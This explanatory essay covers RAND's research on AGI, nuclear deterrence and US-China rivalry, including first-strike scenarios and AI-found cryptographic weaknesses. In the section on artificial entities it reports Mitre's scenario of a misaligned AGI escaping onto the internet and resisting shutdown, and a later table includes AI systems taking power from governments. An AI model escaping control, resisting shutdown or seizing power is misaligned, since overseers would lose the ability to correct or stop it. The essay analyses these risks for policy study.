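# How RAND has analysed artificial general intelligence as a national security problem since 2023

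## RAND's work on AGI and the ideas it draws on

RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation that has worked on US national security since the late 1940s. During the Cold War, its researchers helped develop game theory and the theory of nuclear deterrence, the use of retaliatory threats to dissuade an adversary from attacking. Since 2023, RAND has developed a programme on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Its authors ask what happens between nuclear-armed states, especially the United States and China, if one of them gets AGI first or seems about to. Some writers RAND has published think the state falling behind might use force to stop its rival. Others expect nuclear weapons to keep restraining these states much as before.

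### The 2018 study of AI and nuclear war

RAND's AGI work builds directly on *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a short study by Edward Geist, who trained as a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer. The study drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, where groups of 15 to 19 nuclear specialists, AI researchers and government officials tried to picture the nuclear balance of 2040.

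Geist and Lohn's main case is the mobile missile launcher. Russia and China rely heavily on nuclear missiles that move by road or rail, because an enemy who cannot find a launcher cannot easily destroy it. AI might find launchers by combining data from many sensors, but a launcher can still drive off while the warhead is in the air. On the RAND model that Geist and Lohn used, covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, from a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight. With nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by, one or two warheads would be enough, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. The attacker would therefore have to station forces near the victim's territory and would then have only minutes to use them. The victim, seeing those forces arrive, might conclude that it had to fire its missiles before they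 were destroyed.

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system need only look capable to frighten the other side, and that a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already works. Workshop participants disagreed about whether AI could make such a system work. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an adversary's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on networks that generate realistic fakes, argued that states could always feed such a system false signals. Participants did agree that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

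Geist and Lohn's study stopped short of AGI, concentrating on AI that remained fallible and inferior to people in at least some respects. They set superintelligence aside as irrelevant to nuclear planning because they thought it would either save humanity or destroy it. RAND's later programme starts roughly at the level of AI capability where their study stopped. Geist has joined that programme, co-authoring *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* with Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026).

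### From general warnings to an AGI programme

RAND's 2023 testimony to Congress on AI was mostly about misuse. Jason Matheny, RAND's president and a former White House and intelligence official, warned the Senate's homeland security committee of dangers including new cyber weapons, mass disinformation and engineered pathogens. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) added that commercial firms were driving the technology, largely outside the government's security arrangements and faster than government could adapt.

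Six weeks later he gave a Senate armed services subcommittee more specific advice. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed export controls on advanced chips, safeguards against the theft of large models, and a requirement that companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models (more than 1,000 AI chips, for instance, or more than 100 billion parameters). The danger he described was that hostile states or criminals would use stolen or copied American technology against the United States. He did not mention AGI in either written statement, or the possibility that a rival might attack the United States because American AI was too advanced.

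RAND Europe dealt more directly with nuclear risk in 2024, in a one-month scoping study of military AI for Britain's defence and foreign ministries. Its team interviewed 54 officials and outside experts. In the resulting report, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues ranked AI's effects on escalation and the stability of nuclear deterrence among the most pressing risks, along with the possible catastrophic consequences of AGI. They also complained that debate too often focused on AGI and a few other high-profile subjects at the expense of the rest. They treat AGI as one of many issues and do not work out how it might set two nuclear powers against each other.

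RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the initiative brings together technologists, strategists, economists, philosophers and regional experts to study how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. Mitre and Predd present debate and disagreement as part of the method. They concede that timelines are uncertain but defend the work as a precaution, since a government that assumed AGI would not arrive would have no ideas ready if it did.

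The initiative began inside RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Before the end of 2025, RAND set up a separate centre for the subject, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, and it lists Joel Predd as the director. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, the centre has run hundreds of crisis simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. The guiding question is still about the United States, so most of the work treats an attack as something the country might suffer, provoke or consider.

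### Who pays for the work

Government contracts provide most of RAND's overall funding. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. Just over half came from defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies, and about a fifth came from gifts and foundation grants.

RAND started its AGI work on its own initiative, with no government client, and pays for it from operating income and philanthropy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays that RAND commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, lists eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge and Longview. Several of them have long been concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded two institutes that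 study such risks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, files its $6 million gift for the Technology and Security Policy Center under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It had already given RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, for Matheny to spend at his discretion on several programmes, including a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

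RAND states that its donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Donors may still affect which subjects RAND studies, and without those who worry about AI catastrophe, there might well be no programme of this size on a technology that its own authors call hypothetical. Not all of the programme's conclusions are alarming. In the volume that those donors helped to pay for, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven, Smith and Sytsma, 2026), the most recent report in the series, instead lists RAND's own resources as its funding, which include unrestricted gifts and income from its investment fund.

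### Four kinds of publication

RAND publishes several kinds of text on its website, which go through different checks, but news stories tend to call all of them "a RAND study".

Research reports are RAND's most formal publications. RAND says that all of them undergo rigorous peer review, and it prints that statement in, for example, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which describes a simulated Chinese crash programme. Reviewers of a report like this can check whether it records the players' discussions properly and draws sensible lessons from them, but not whether real leaders would behave like the players.

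"Expert Insights" are shorter essays. RAND describes the series as perspectives on timely policy issues and does not promise peer review in that description, though its general quality-assurance policy covers all its research publications. Much of the argument about AGI and war has appeared in this form, including the paper on AGI's five hard national security problems, which gave the programme its first framework. Geist and Lohn's 2018 study belongs to the same class, as does the Perry World House volume. The volume's editors corrected spelling and tidied the prose but otherwise printed the papers as submitted. Most of the contributors were outsiders whom RAND and its partner had invited to disagree.

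Testimony carries the least institutional weight. When Jim Mitre, one of the initiative's founders, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, his printed statement carried a note that it was "not a research publication" and that the opinions were his alone. The difference is easy to miss because RAND's page for Matheny's testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), puts it under the heading "Expert Insights". The programme also publishes blog essays on its Substack, which Mitre and Predd call an experiment and a complement to the longer research.

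An argument is not wrong just because it was published in a form that gets less review. Readers can check Fearon's reasoning whether or not a referee did. Review matters more when an author asserts that something is likely without giving reasoning that readers can check.

### What the terms mean

In his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. This breadth distinguishes AGI from systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go but could only play Go. Mitre's example of the new kind of capability is a model that supplies, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

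Other RAND publications define the term a little differently. Most contributors to the Perry World House volume also expected a degree of autonomy, according to its editors. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, their report on a simulated revolt of rogue AI agents, point out that some definitions depend on how quickly the system could reach superhuman levels. This speed matters for the question of war because a rival has much less time to find a peaceful answer to a system that outgrows human ability within weeks than to one that replaces office workers over a decade.

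A preventive attack is the use of force now to stop an expected later loss of relative power. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, because its leaders feared what Iraq might become, although Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack. A preemptive attack is the use of force in the belief that the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. Bombing a data centre because it may produce AGI in two years would therefore be preventive. Authors do not always distinguish between the two terms. Mitre warned that misjudging a rival's AGI could lead to "preemptive strategies", a phrase that seems to cover both.

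Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines on patrol provide it because they could still fire after an enemy had destroyed every silo and bomber base at home. A splendid first strike removes this ability. It would have to destroy every submarine at sea, along with the silos, bombers and mobile launchers, before any of them could respond.

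Mitre applied the term to computer networks. His "splendid first cyber strike" would exploit weaknesses in the enemy's defences so thoroughly that the enemy could not strike back in cyberspace. As described, it would leave the enemy's nuclear missiles in place, so it would achieve far less than the nuclear version.

Crisis stability is high when neither side in a confrontation has a strong reason to escalate. Geist and Lohn cite Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s as cases where it was low. Leaders were under great pressure not to back down, and each movement of nuclear forces meant as a signal could look like preparation for war. Geist and Lohn distinguish crisis stability from first-strike stability, which exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without fear of devastating retaliation. The two can conflict, because a threat of massive, automatic retaliation discourages a surprise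 attack but can turn a false alarm into a war during a crisis.

### Why fear of losing a deterrent can lead to force

A nuclear deterrent protects a state from invasion and blackmail. Suppose its government comes to believe that a rival's AI will soon be able to find all its launchers or disable its command system. Once that happens, the rival can dictate terms. If the state is ever going to use its missiles, or the threat of them, to halt the rival's project, it must do so while they are still effective. A promise of good behaviour from the rival helps little because nothing would bind the rival to it afterwards, which scholars call the commitment problem. In a crisis, the state also faces a more immediate pressure to fire its weapons before it loses them.

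This gives a state a motive to attack, but it doesn't mean the state will. Attacking a nuclear power that can still retaliate risks immediate destruction, which is what the attacker fears will happen later. The state also has other options. Geist and Lohn expected a state in this position to feel pressure either to strike first or to expand its arsenal, and nearly all the historical cases in their study are of the second kind. Soviet leaders who feared a decapitating strike built Perimetr, a system for passing launch authority to field commanders if contact with the leadership failed. Russia later responded to American missile defences and targeting with a new heavy missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Some of these measures made accidents more likely.

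AGI could break this pattern if the loss looked both complete and imminent, since a state cannot design and build a new submarine force in six months. RAND's researchers disagree about whether it would look that way to a government in Beijing, Moscow or Washington. Their answers are hard to compare unless each specifies who would attack whom, by what means, for what reason and how likely the attack is. In Geist and Lohn's mobile-launcher scenario, Russia or China, as the weaker nuclear power, fires nuclear missiles at the United States because it believes it is about to be disarmed. They give no probability, but say that AI has significant potential to upset nuclear stability by 2040.

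## The five hard national security problems

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which sets out five ways AGI could endanger the United States. The paper is much broader but much less detailed than Geist and Lohn's account of one route to nuclear war. Mitre presented the same five problems to a Senate subcommittee a month later.

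Mitre and Predd begin with the discovery of nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. Physicists elsewhere soon saw that a bomb might be possible, and Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt the next year helped start the American effort to build one first. People who want an all-out national effort on AGI often invoke this history because they expect the first state with AGI to gain a military lead that nobody can reverse.

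Physicists had a clear technical path from fission to a weapon, but Mitre and Predd think AI researchers have no such path from existing models to something that would give its owner a decisive advantage. A government that began a "Manhattan Project" for AGI would therefore not know quite what it was trying to build.

They don't conclude that the government can wait, because the next model might still have a decisive capability. Mitre and Predd call the threshold to AGI "potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. Observers of the first atomic test in 1945 could see that the bomb worked, but a company could reach AGI while its own staff still disagreed about whether it had. Foreign intelligence analysts would have even less evidence.

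### Wonder weapons

Mitre and Predd use "wonder weapon" to mean a decisive military capability that AGI might suddenly give whoever has AGI first. Mitre gave the senators the example of a splendid first cyber strike. He thought such a first-mover advantage could upset the military balance in important regions, speed up the technological race and create proliferation risks. He did not explain the proliferation risks, but thieves can copy software far more easily than a nuclear weapon.

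Earlier in his testimony, Mitre asked what Washington would do if an AI company announced a model that could supply a million top programmers. He expected such a model to significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, but left open which side would benefit. The topic suited the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) hearing, which was about cyber operations and whose other two witnesses came from AI companies. The next day, The Washington Times (2025) opened its story by reporting that RAND had warned lawmakers to prepare for the sudden emergence of wonder weapons, though it later quoted Mitre's more careful wording, which used "might".

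The testimony gives the programmers and the strike as separate examples and does not explain how one would lead to the other. Presumably the attacker would use many copies of the model to search the adversary's software for unreported flaws, and other copies to write programs that exploit them. Operators would then plant the programs in the adversary's networks, including the ones its own cyber units use, and set them all off together.

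Several of these steps need more than programming talent. An attacker must have a piece of software to search it for flaws, and armed forces keep much of theirs private and run some of it on networks with no connection to the internet. The attacker also has to find out which machines matter. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, needed detailed knowledge of the equipment even though they were targeting a single plant. A million programmers could write the attack code much faster, but they could not by themselves find out what equipment is inside a closed facility in another country.

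Mitre's definition also requires the strike to succeed completely, which is a hard standard to meet. As an illustration, suppose an adversary has 20 cyber units that could retaliate, and an attack has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker disables all 20 only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 percent per unit, this rises to about 82 percent, leaving roughly one chance in five that at least one unit survives and could retaliate. The attacker's odds would be better if all the units depended on one piece of software with the same flaw, and worse if some kept their tools on disconnected machines or on computers abroad.

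The attacker must also be confident that the strike will work before launching it, but it can't rehearse the whole strike on the real target. Meanwhile, the adversary may be repairing its systems, perhaps with a model almost as good. The owner of the million programmers could also use them for defence, and might prefer to, because they would have full access to its own code but only partial access to anyone else's.

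These obstacles do not rule out a splendid first cyber strike. A system much better than the best human programmers might find ways through them that people have not thought of, and Mitre offered the strike as a possibility, without estimating its likelihood. The state that is ahead would launch the strike, but the state that is behind would have a reason to use force before it came, or afterwards if it took the loss of its networks as the start of a larger war. The danger of it using force afterwards would be greatest if the disabled networks also carried warnings or orders for its nuclear forces.

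### Systemic shifts in power

AGI could also change the balance of power without providing a single decisive weapon. Mitre relies here on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) and its lesson that a state's ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. One of Horowitz's cases is the aircraft carrier, which Britain's navy pioneered, but it was the American and Japanese navies that learned to build fleets around carriers and fought the Pacific war with them.

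Mitre named three military contests that widespread use of AGI could upend. The first is between hiders and finders, which underlies Geist and Lohn's worry about mobile launchers. The second is between precision and mass. For decades the United States has relied on fairly small numbers of accurate, expensive weapons, and cheap machine intelligence might let a state with more factories field accurate weapons in huge numbers. The third is between centralised and decentralised command. AGI might let a headquarters direct every unit itself, but units with their own AGI might be able to keep fighting after losing contact with headquarters.

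He did not predict who would win any of these contests, but he expected the states best placed to exploit and manage the changes to gain much more influence. In later studies of military and economic power, RAND has tried to work out how large such gains could be.

If Horowitz's lesson holds for AGI, the state that loses the race to invent it has less reason to panic. China could reach AGI a year after the United States and still gain the greater advantage by using it in more factories and military units. A Chinese government that believed this would do better to spend money on adoption than to risk war over an American laboratory.

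A slow shift can still lead to war. Before 1914, German generals watched Russia expand its army and its railways, and some argued for fighting soon, while Germany could still win. They were responding to a trend they expected to continue, not to a wonder weapon. AGI could create the same temptation if a government became convinced that its rival's economy and forces would pull further ahead every year. But a government in that position would have years to find allies, copy the technology or bargain.

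### Nonexperts and artificial entities

The next two problems are less about rivalry between states. Mitre feared that AGI could become a "malicious mentor" that explains to untrained people, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons such as virulent malware. He distinguished knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction from building one, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. But he thought those barriers were falling too, partly because AI agents may be able to carry out some of the tasks. The attackers would be criminals, terrorists or individuals, whom a government can't deter by threatening cities, as it can with another state.

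The other problem is an AGI so autonomous that it amounts to an independent actor in world affairs. Mitre described a system with advanced programming skills that escapes onto the internet and makes consequential decisions beyond anyone's control. It might be misaligned, meaning it operates in ways its designers did not intend. In the extreme case, it would resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its objectives. Mitre cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warned the Senate of this danger in 2023.

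A state might attack a rival's AI project solely to prevent a loss of control. Chinese leaders who thought an American company was about to lose control of a dangerous system could want to stop it even if they did not fear American power. In Mitre's account, states could fight because they fear what a rival will do with AGI. He did not connect loss of control to conflict between states.

### Instability and the use of force

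The fifth problem relates most directly to war, and Mitre gave it a single paragraph. Mitre argued that countries and companies racing for AGI could create a period of instability, with tensions like those of the nuclear arms race. The pursuit of superiority might then bring on the conflict it was supposed to deter, even if nobody reached AGI.

According to the paper, beliefs about whether AGI is feasible and how much the first mover would gain could matter as much as the technology. How much risk a government will tolerate before it acts depends on its view of its rival's capabilities and intentions. Misjudging either could lead to "preemptive strategies or arms buildups".

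That phrase is the closest the testimony comes to describing a rival's use of force. Mitre named no attacker or target, gave no probability, and did not say whether the attack would involve sabotage, missiles or an invasion. He mentioned nuclear weapons only as a comparison, when he referred to the arms race. The paper he wrote with Predd also uses fission as a comparison in its opening. He never suggested that China or Russia might threaten nuclear war to halt an American AGI project, so the five problems are not evidence from RAND for that danger.

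His claim about perception has good historical support. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had only a handful, but the error led the United States to build hundreds. Such an arms buildup is the milder of Mitre's two outcomes. It's much harder to find a nuclear-armed state that has attacked another over a technology it feared the other might soon have. Mitre did not try to say when a mistaken belief would lead to an attack and when it would lead only to more weapons. RAND's later authors disagree most on this question.

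### Why a remedy for one problem can worsen another

In a June 2025 talk, Mitre stressed that reducing one of the five risks could unintentionally worsen another. The clearest example is racing to develop a wonder weapon.

In a hypothetical case, the American government decides that a splendid first cyber strike is possible and that China may be two years from being able to carry one out. It starts a secret crash programme, buys most of the advanced chips available, and moves the best researchers into guarded buildings. This lowers the chance that China gets the weapon first, so the programme succeeds as a response to the wonder-weapon problem.

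China, however, would probably notice the programme. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. Chips, power stations and vanished researchers would be at least as easy to spot. Chinese leaders would then have to guess how far the programme had got and what it was for, and its secrecy would make them more likely to assume the worst. They could speed up their own work, steal the American model, sabotage the programme or threaten force. An American promise never to use the weapon would not reassure them much, because of the commitment problem. The programme's success would therefore make the instability problem worse.

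Racing to build AGI in secret would affect the other problems as well. Guarded buildings make it harder for terrorists to get hold of the model. But haste leaves less time to check whether the system will stay under control, and secrecy slows the spread of AGI through the rest of the economy and the armed forces, where Horowitz's lesson suggests the lasting gains are. Not racing might calm China, but it might also let China build AGI first.

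Mitre proposed the five problems as a rubric for judging how well the next National Defense Strategy prepared for AGI. They work well as a checklist because they make it easy to see what a plan that deals only with the race leaves out. They are less useful when a plan helps with one problem and worsens another, because neither the paper nor the testimony ranks the problems or explains how to weigh them. Michael Chase and William Marcellino, also of RAND, have since gone through the list to examine where the United States and China have reasons to fight or cooperate.

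### The cryptography findings of December 2026

When Mitre testified, the sudden arrival of a dangerous cyber capability was hypothetical. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. This partly fits Mitre's description. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and it depends on mathematical problems that an outsider can't solve in any useful amount of time. The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, so they affect everyone who uses those methods, including governments.

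The companies had told the US government first. Three days before their announcement, the NSA, the government's codebreaking and communications security agency, and two other government offices confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it, which does not rule out a narrower or slower threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that, on the same day as the statement, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

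A cryptographic weakness can alarm cryptographers but be useless to spies, for example if it cuts the work of an attack from a billion years to a million. Earlier AI results were roughly of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reported a strong attack on HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) reports that independent cryptographers found this attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

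The December findings are separate from these and look more serious because they concern methods that people now rely on. The public can't tell how much more serious they are, since the companies have named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke two days before the companies' announcement. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the announcement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent.

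The findings support part of the wonder-weapon idea. General-purpose models found flaws in systems that cryptographers had tried for years to break. Private companies knew about the flaws before any government did, and for a while only a few people knew which systems were vulnerable. A state in their position could have kept quiet and read other countries' messages, including old ones, since the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If the flaws extend to digital signatures, an attacker might be able to disguise malicious software as a genuine update, which would remove one obstacle to a splendid first cyber strike.

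They give much less support to the idea of a decisive advantage. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so neither had a monopoly even within one country, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The official post-quantum standards also offer a remedy, since they rest on different mathematics and do not share the flaws, but switching to them takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the NSA warned buyers that some equipment has its cryptography built in for its whole working life. The first mover therefore gets a head start that could last months or years but shrinks as others upgrade.

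A country can also read an enemy's messages without being able to disable its forces. Britain read much of Germany's secret radio traffic during the Second World War but still had to fight German forces. The advantage was large, but it depended on Germany not finding out.

Officials in Beijing know that American companies have found flaws in cryptography that China may use, that Washington heard about them first, and that the details are secret. They have also read an official American statement calling these systems "Super Intelligence" and celebrating American leadership in them. They can't tell whether the NSA is already exploiting the flaws, which is the uncertainty about a rival's capabilities that Mitre warned of. The announcement did give China one reassurance, because everyone, including Chinese engineers, could read its advice to upgrade and its guidance on which standards were still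 sound.

The choice between secrecy and openness is another case in which one remedy undermines another. Criminals and hostile states could use the details if they came out, but keeping them secret makes it harder for defenders to decide what to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't identify the weak methods while the experts who could explain them stay silent. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already shut down AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks such a ban is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar case, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If she is right, the United States would lose its warning time under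 a ban, while its rivals' programmes would continue unaffected.

### Planning for the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that a government facing such uncertain dangers should plan for the hardest cases before it knows whether they will happen. They point to three presidents whose plans collapsed. George W. Bush wanted to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back, and Joe Biden wanted a stable relationship with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. In each case, Chorev and Predd argue, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those trends might take.

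They expect AGI to be even more disruptive, and think it could force American leaders to make decisions this decade or even during the current presidential term. They argue that optimists and sceptics about AI should both want a government that has thought through the trade-offs in advance and begun practical steps to reduce the risks and strengthen American competitiveness. They also predict that some ideas that now look infeasible or unnecessary will seem obvious in hindsight.

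This is a reasonable case for preparation, and more modest than the title suggests, because a government can plan for an event without believing it's likely. But Chorev and Predd's three examples are all surprises for which leaders had prepared too little. In 2003, the United States made the opposite mistake. The Bush administration assumed the worst about Iraq's weapons programmes, invaded to stop them, and found no stockpiles. If Chinese leaders reasoned the same way about American AGI, they would assume it was about to leave them defenceless, and American planners who take Chorev and Predd's advice would have to prepare for that too.

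## How AGI could change the balance of power

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures. In one, Chinese leaders decide that American AI is about to leave them permanently behind and that they must take radical action. In the other seven, AGI changes the balance of power, or fails to arrive, without a rival trying to stop it by force. The report defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, which is slightly stricter than Mitre's definition.

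### Two axes and eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues sort their AGI futures by how centralised development is and who gains from it. Development is centralised if one actor is clearly ahead and decentralised if several race closely. AGI may strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or development may halt.

How centralised AGI development becomes depends largely on cost. If AGI needs enormous data centres, only a few companies and states can build it, but a technical shortcut could allow many more to do so. Governments can also influence the number of developers, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. A finished model is only software, so theft or a public release could quickly end a monopoly.

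| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The United States and its allies | No war, but the allies deny rivals chips and data |
| Cold War 2 | Mainly the United States and China | China, which reaches rough parity | A tense standoff that could become a war by accident |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | No state | Attacks and accidents from many directions |
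| The Corked Bottle | Several countries, until a treaty | No state | Both great powers cheat on the treaty |
| The New '90s | The United States | The United States | None, because rivals are too weak |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | China | No war, and China gains influence through technology and investment |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AGI systems | Systems take power from governments |
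| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States leads | No state, because development halts | China may threaten force, perhaps over Taiwan |

The RAND researchers chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences and warn that these outcomes may be unlikely. They drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and watch for signs that one of them is failing. They drafted initial scenarios from published research and industry statements, discussed them in confidential interviews with 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then revised them.

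The interviews give little support to the war scenario. The interviewees, most of them experts on AI, were shown futures that included a scientific renaissance, a halt to AGI, rule by AI, dominance by one country or alliance, and anarchy, but not a war between great powers. They could suggest other futures, so one of them may have raised war, but the published summary of their views does not mention a state attacking to stop a rival's AGI. Pavel and colleagues give no probabilities, so one war scenario out of eight does not mean a one-in-eight chance of war.

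### What sets off the war scenario

The scenario in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" begins with a growing American lead. Chinese leaders see their relative power falling because of American AI, changes in the structure of American forces, and export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. They mainly fear economic strangulation and losing control at home. They might respond by trying harder to control Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and by threatening to take it by force. Nobody uses or threatens to use a nuclear weapon. The scenario ends with a warning that the conflict could spiral out of control, but there is no explanation of how the conflict would halt AGI development.

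The three precedents offered for attacking a rival to stop its technology are Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the Stuxnet operation against Iran. Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the states that attacked them and had no nuclear weapons. Pearl Harbor fits better, because Japan was the weaker state and attacked after the United States had cut off its oil. But the United States had no nuclear weapons in 1941 either, so none of the three cases shows a state attacking a nuclear power to stop its technology.

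Pavel and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They point out that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade, which could make it more cautious. But they think this caution might fail if Chinese leaders believed, even wrongly, that AGI would decide long-term national power. They also concede that the scenario only works if controlling a few key points, such as chip factories, can hold back a rival's AI. If it can't, AGI would probably spread to many actors, and China would have less reason to fight over Taiwan.

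"The New '90s" begins from nearly the same position and ends peacefully. American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, while foreign developers are more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it. The scenario assumes that AI is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control of the technology instead of letting it spread. It also assumes that adversaries become too weak to challenge American leadership. It leaves out the period before the American lead is complete, when a rival can still act and has the strongest reason to do so.

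### A treaty that both sides break

In the scenario "The Corked Bottle", a serious AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into signing a treaty that limits AGI development and lets international monitors into each country's data centres. The United States and China both sign but keep funding AGI work that breaks the rules. RAND classifies the scenario as halted development, although the treaty only slows the two countries down.

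Inspection is patchy, so each government looks for indirect signs of cheating, such as a burst of scientific discoveries or unusually fast economic growth. These are poor evidence, since AI that the treaty allows could produce them too. Both governments also distrust their own systems, which they struggle to test well enough for military use. Either government could leave the treaty and race openly for military dominance, or start using systems close to AGI in peacetime operations. Pavel and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. They describe the situation as stable for now but always close to "mutual destruction".

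The scenario does not include an attack, but one could plausibly follow. If China found a hidden American data centre, it would learn that the United States was ahead and had lied about it. The treaty would also have given China grounds for a legal complaint and perhaps the location of other sites. But a slower race gives both governments more time to respond without force.

In the "Cold War 2" scenario, war could start even if no one wants to stop AGI. The United States and China develop roughly equal systems, and the United States loses its military edge. Both send autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines into an already tense area around Taiwan and the South China Sea. These machines could clash by mistake, or one government could misread what the other's machines are doing. Pavel and colleagues suggest reducing these risks through greater openness about AI development and unofficial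 talks between experts. No state in any of the eight scenarios sabotages a rival's AI project.

### Four competitions in future warfare

Pavel and colleagues mostly assume that AGI will make a state militarily stronger. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and six RAND colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might do so. It divides warfare into four "building block" competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, cyber offence versus cyber defence, and centralised versus decentralised command and control. Mitre had named versions of all but the cyber competition in his testimony.

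The paper favours quantity over quality. It uses Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War that applies when every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many enemies it faces and how effective each one is. A side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft. Numbers matter so much because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets.

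ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example in which 300 superb fighters face 950 cheaper ones, and each superb fighter is nine times as effective. The superb force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheaper force has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins with about 300 fighters left. By this calculation, a force three times as large offsets a ninefold advantage in quality. The ninefold figure comes from comparing the German Me 262 jet with the American P-51 Mustang in the Second World War. Burdette and his colleagues think this is probably about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent.

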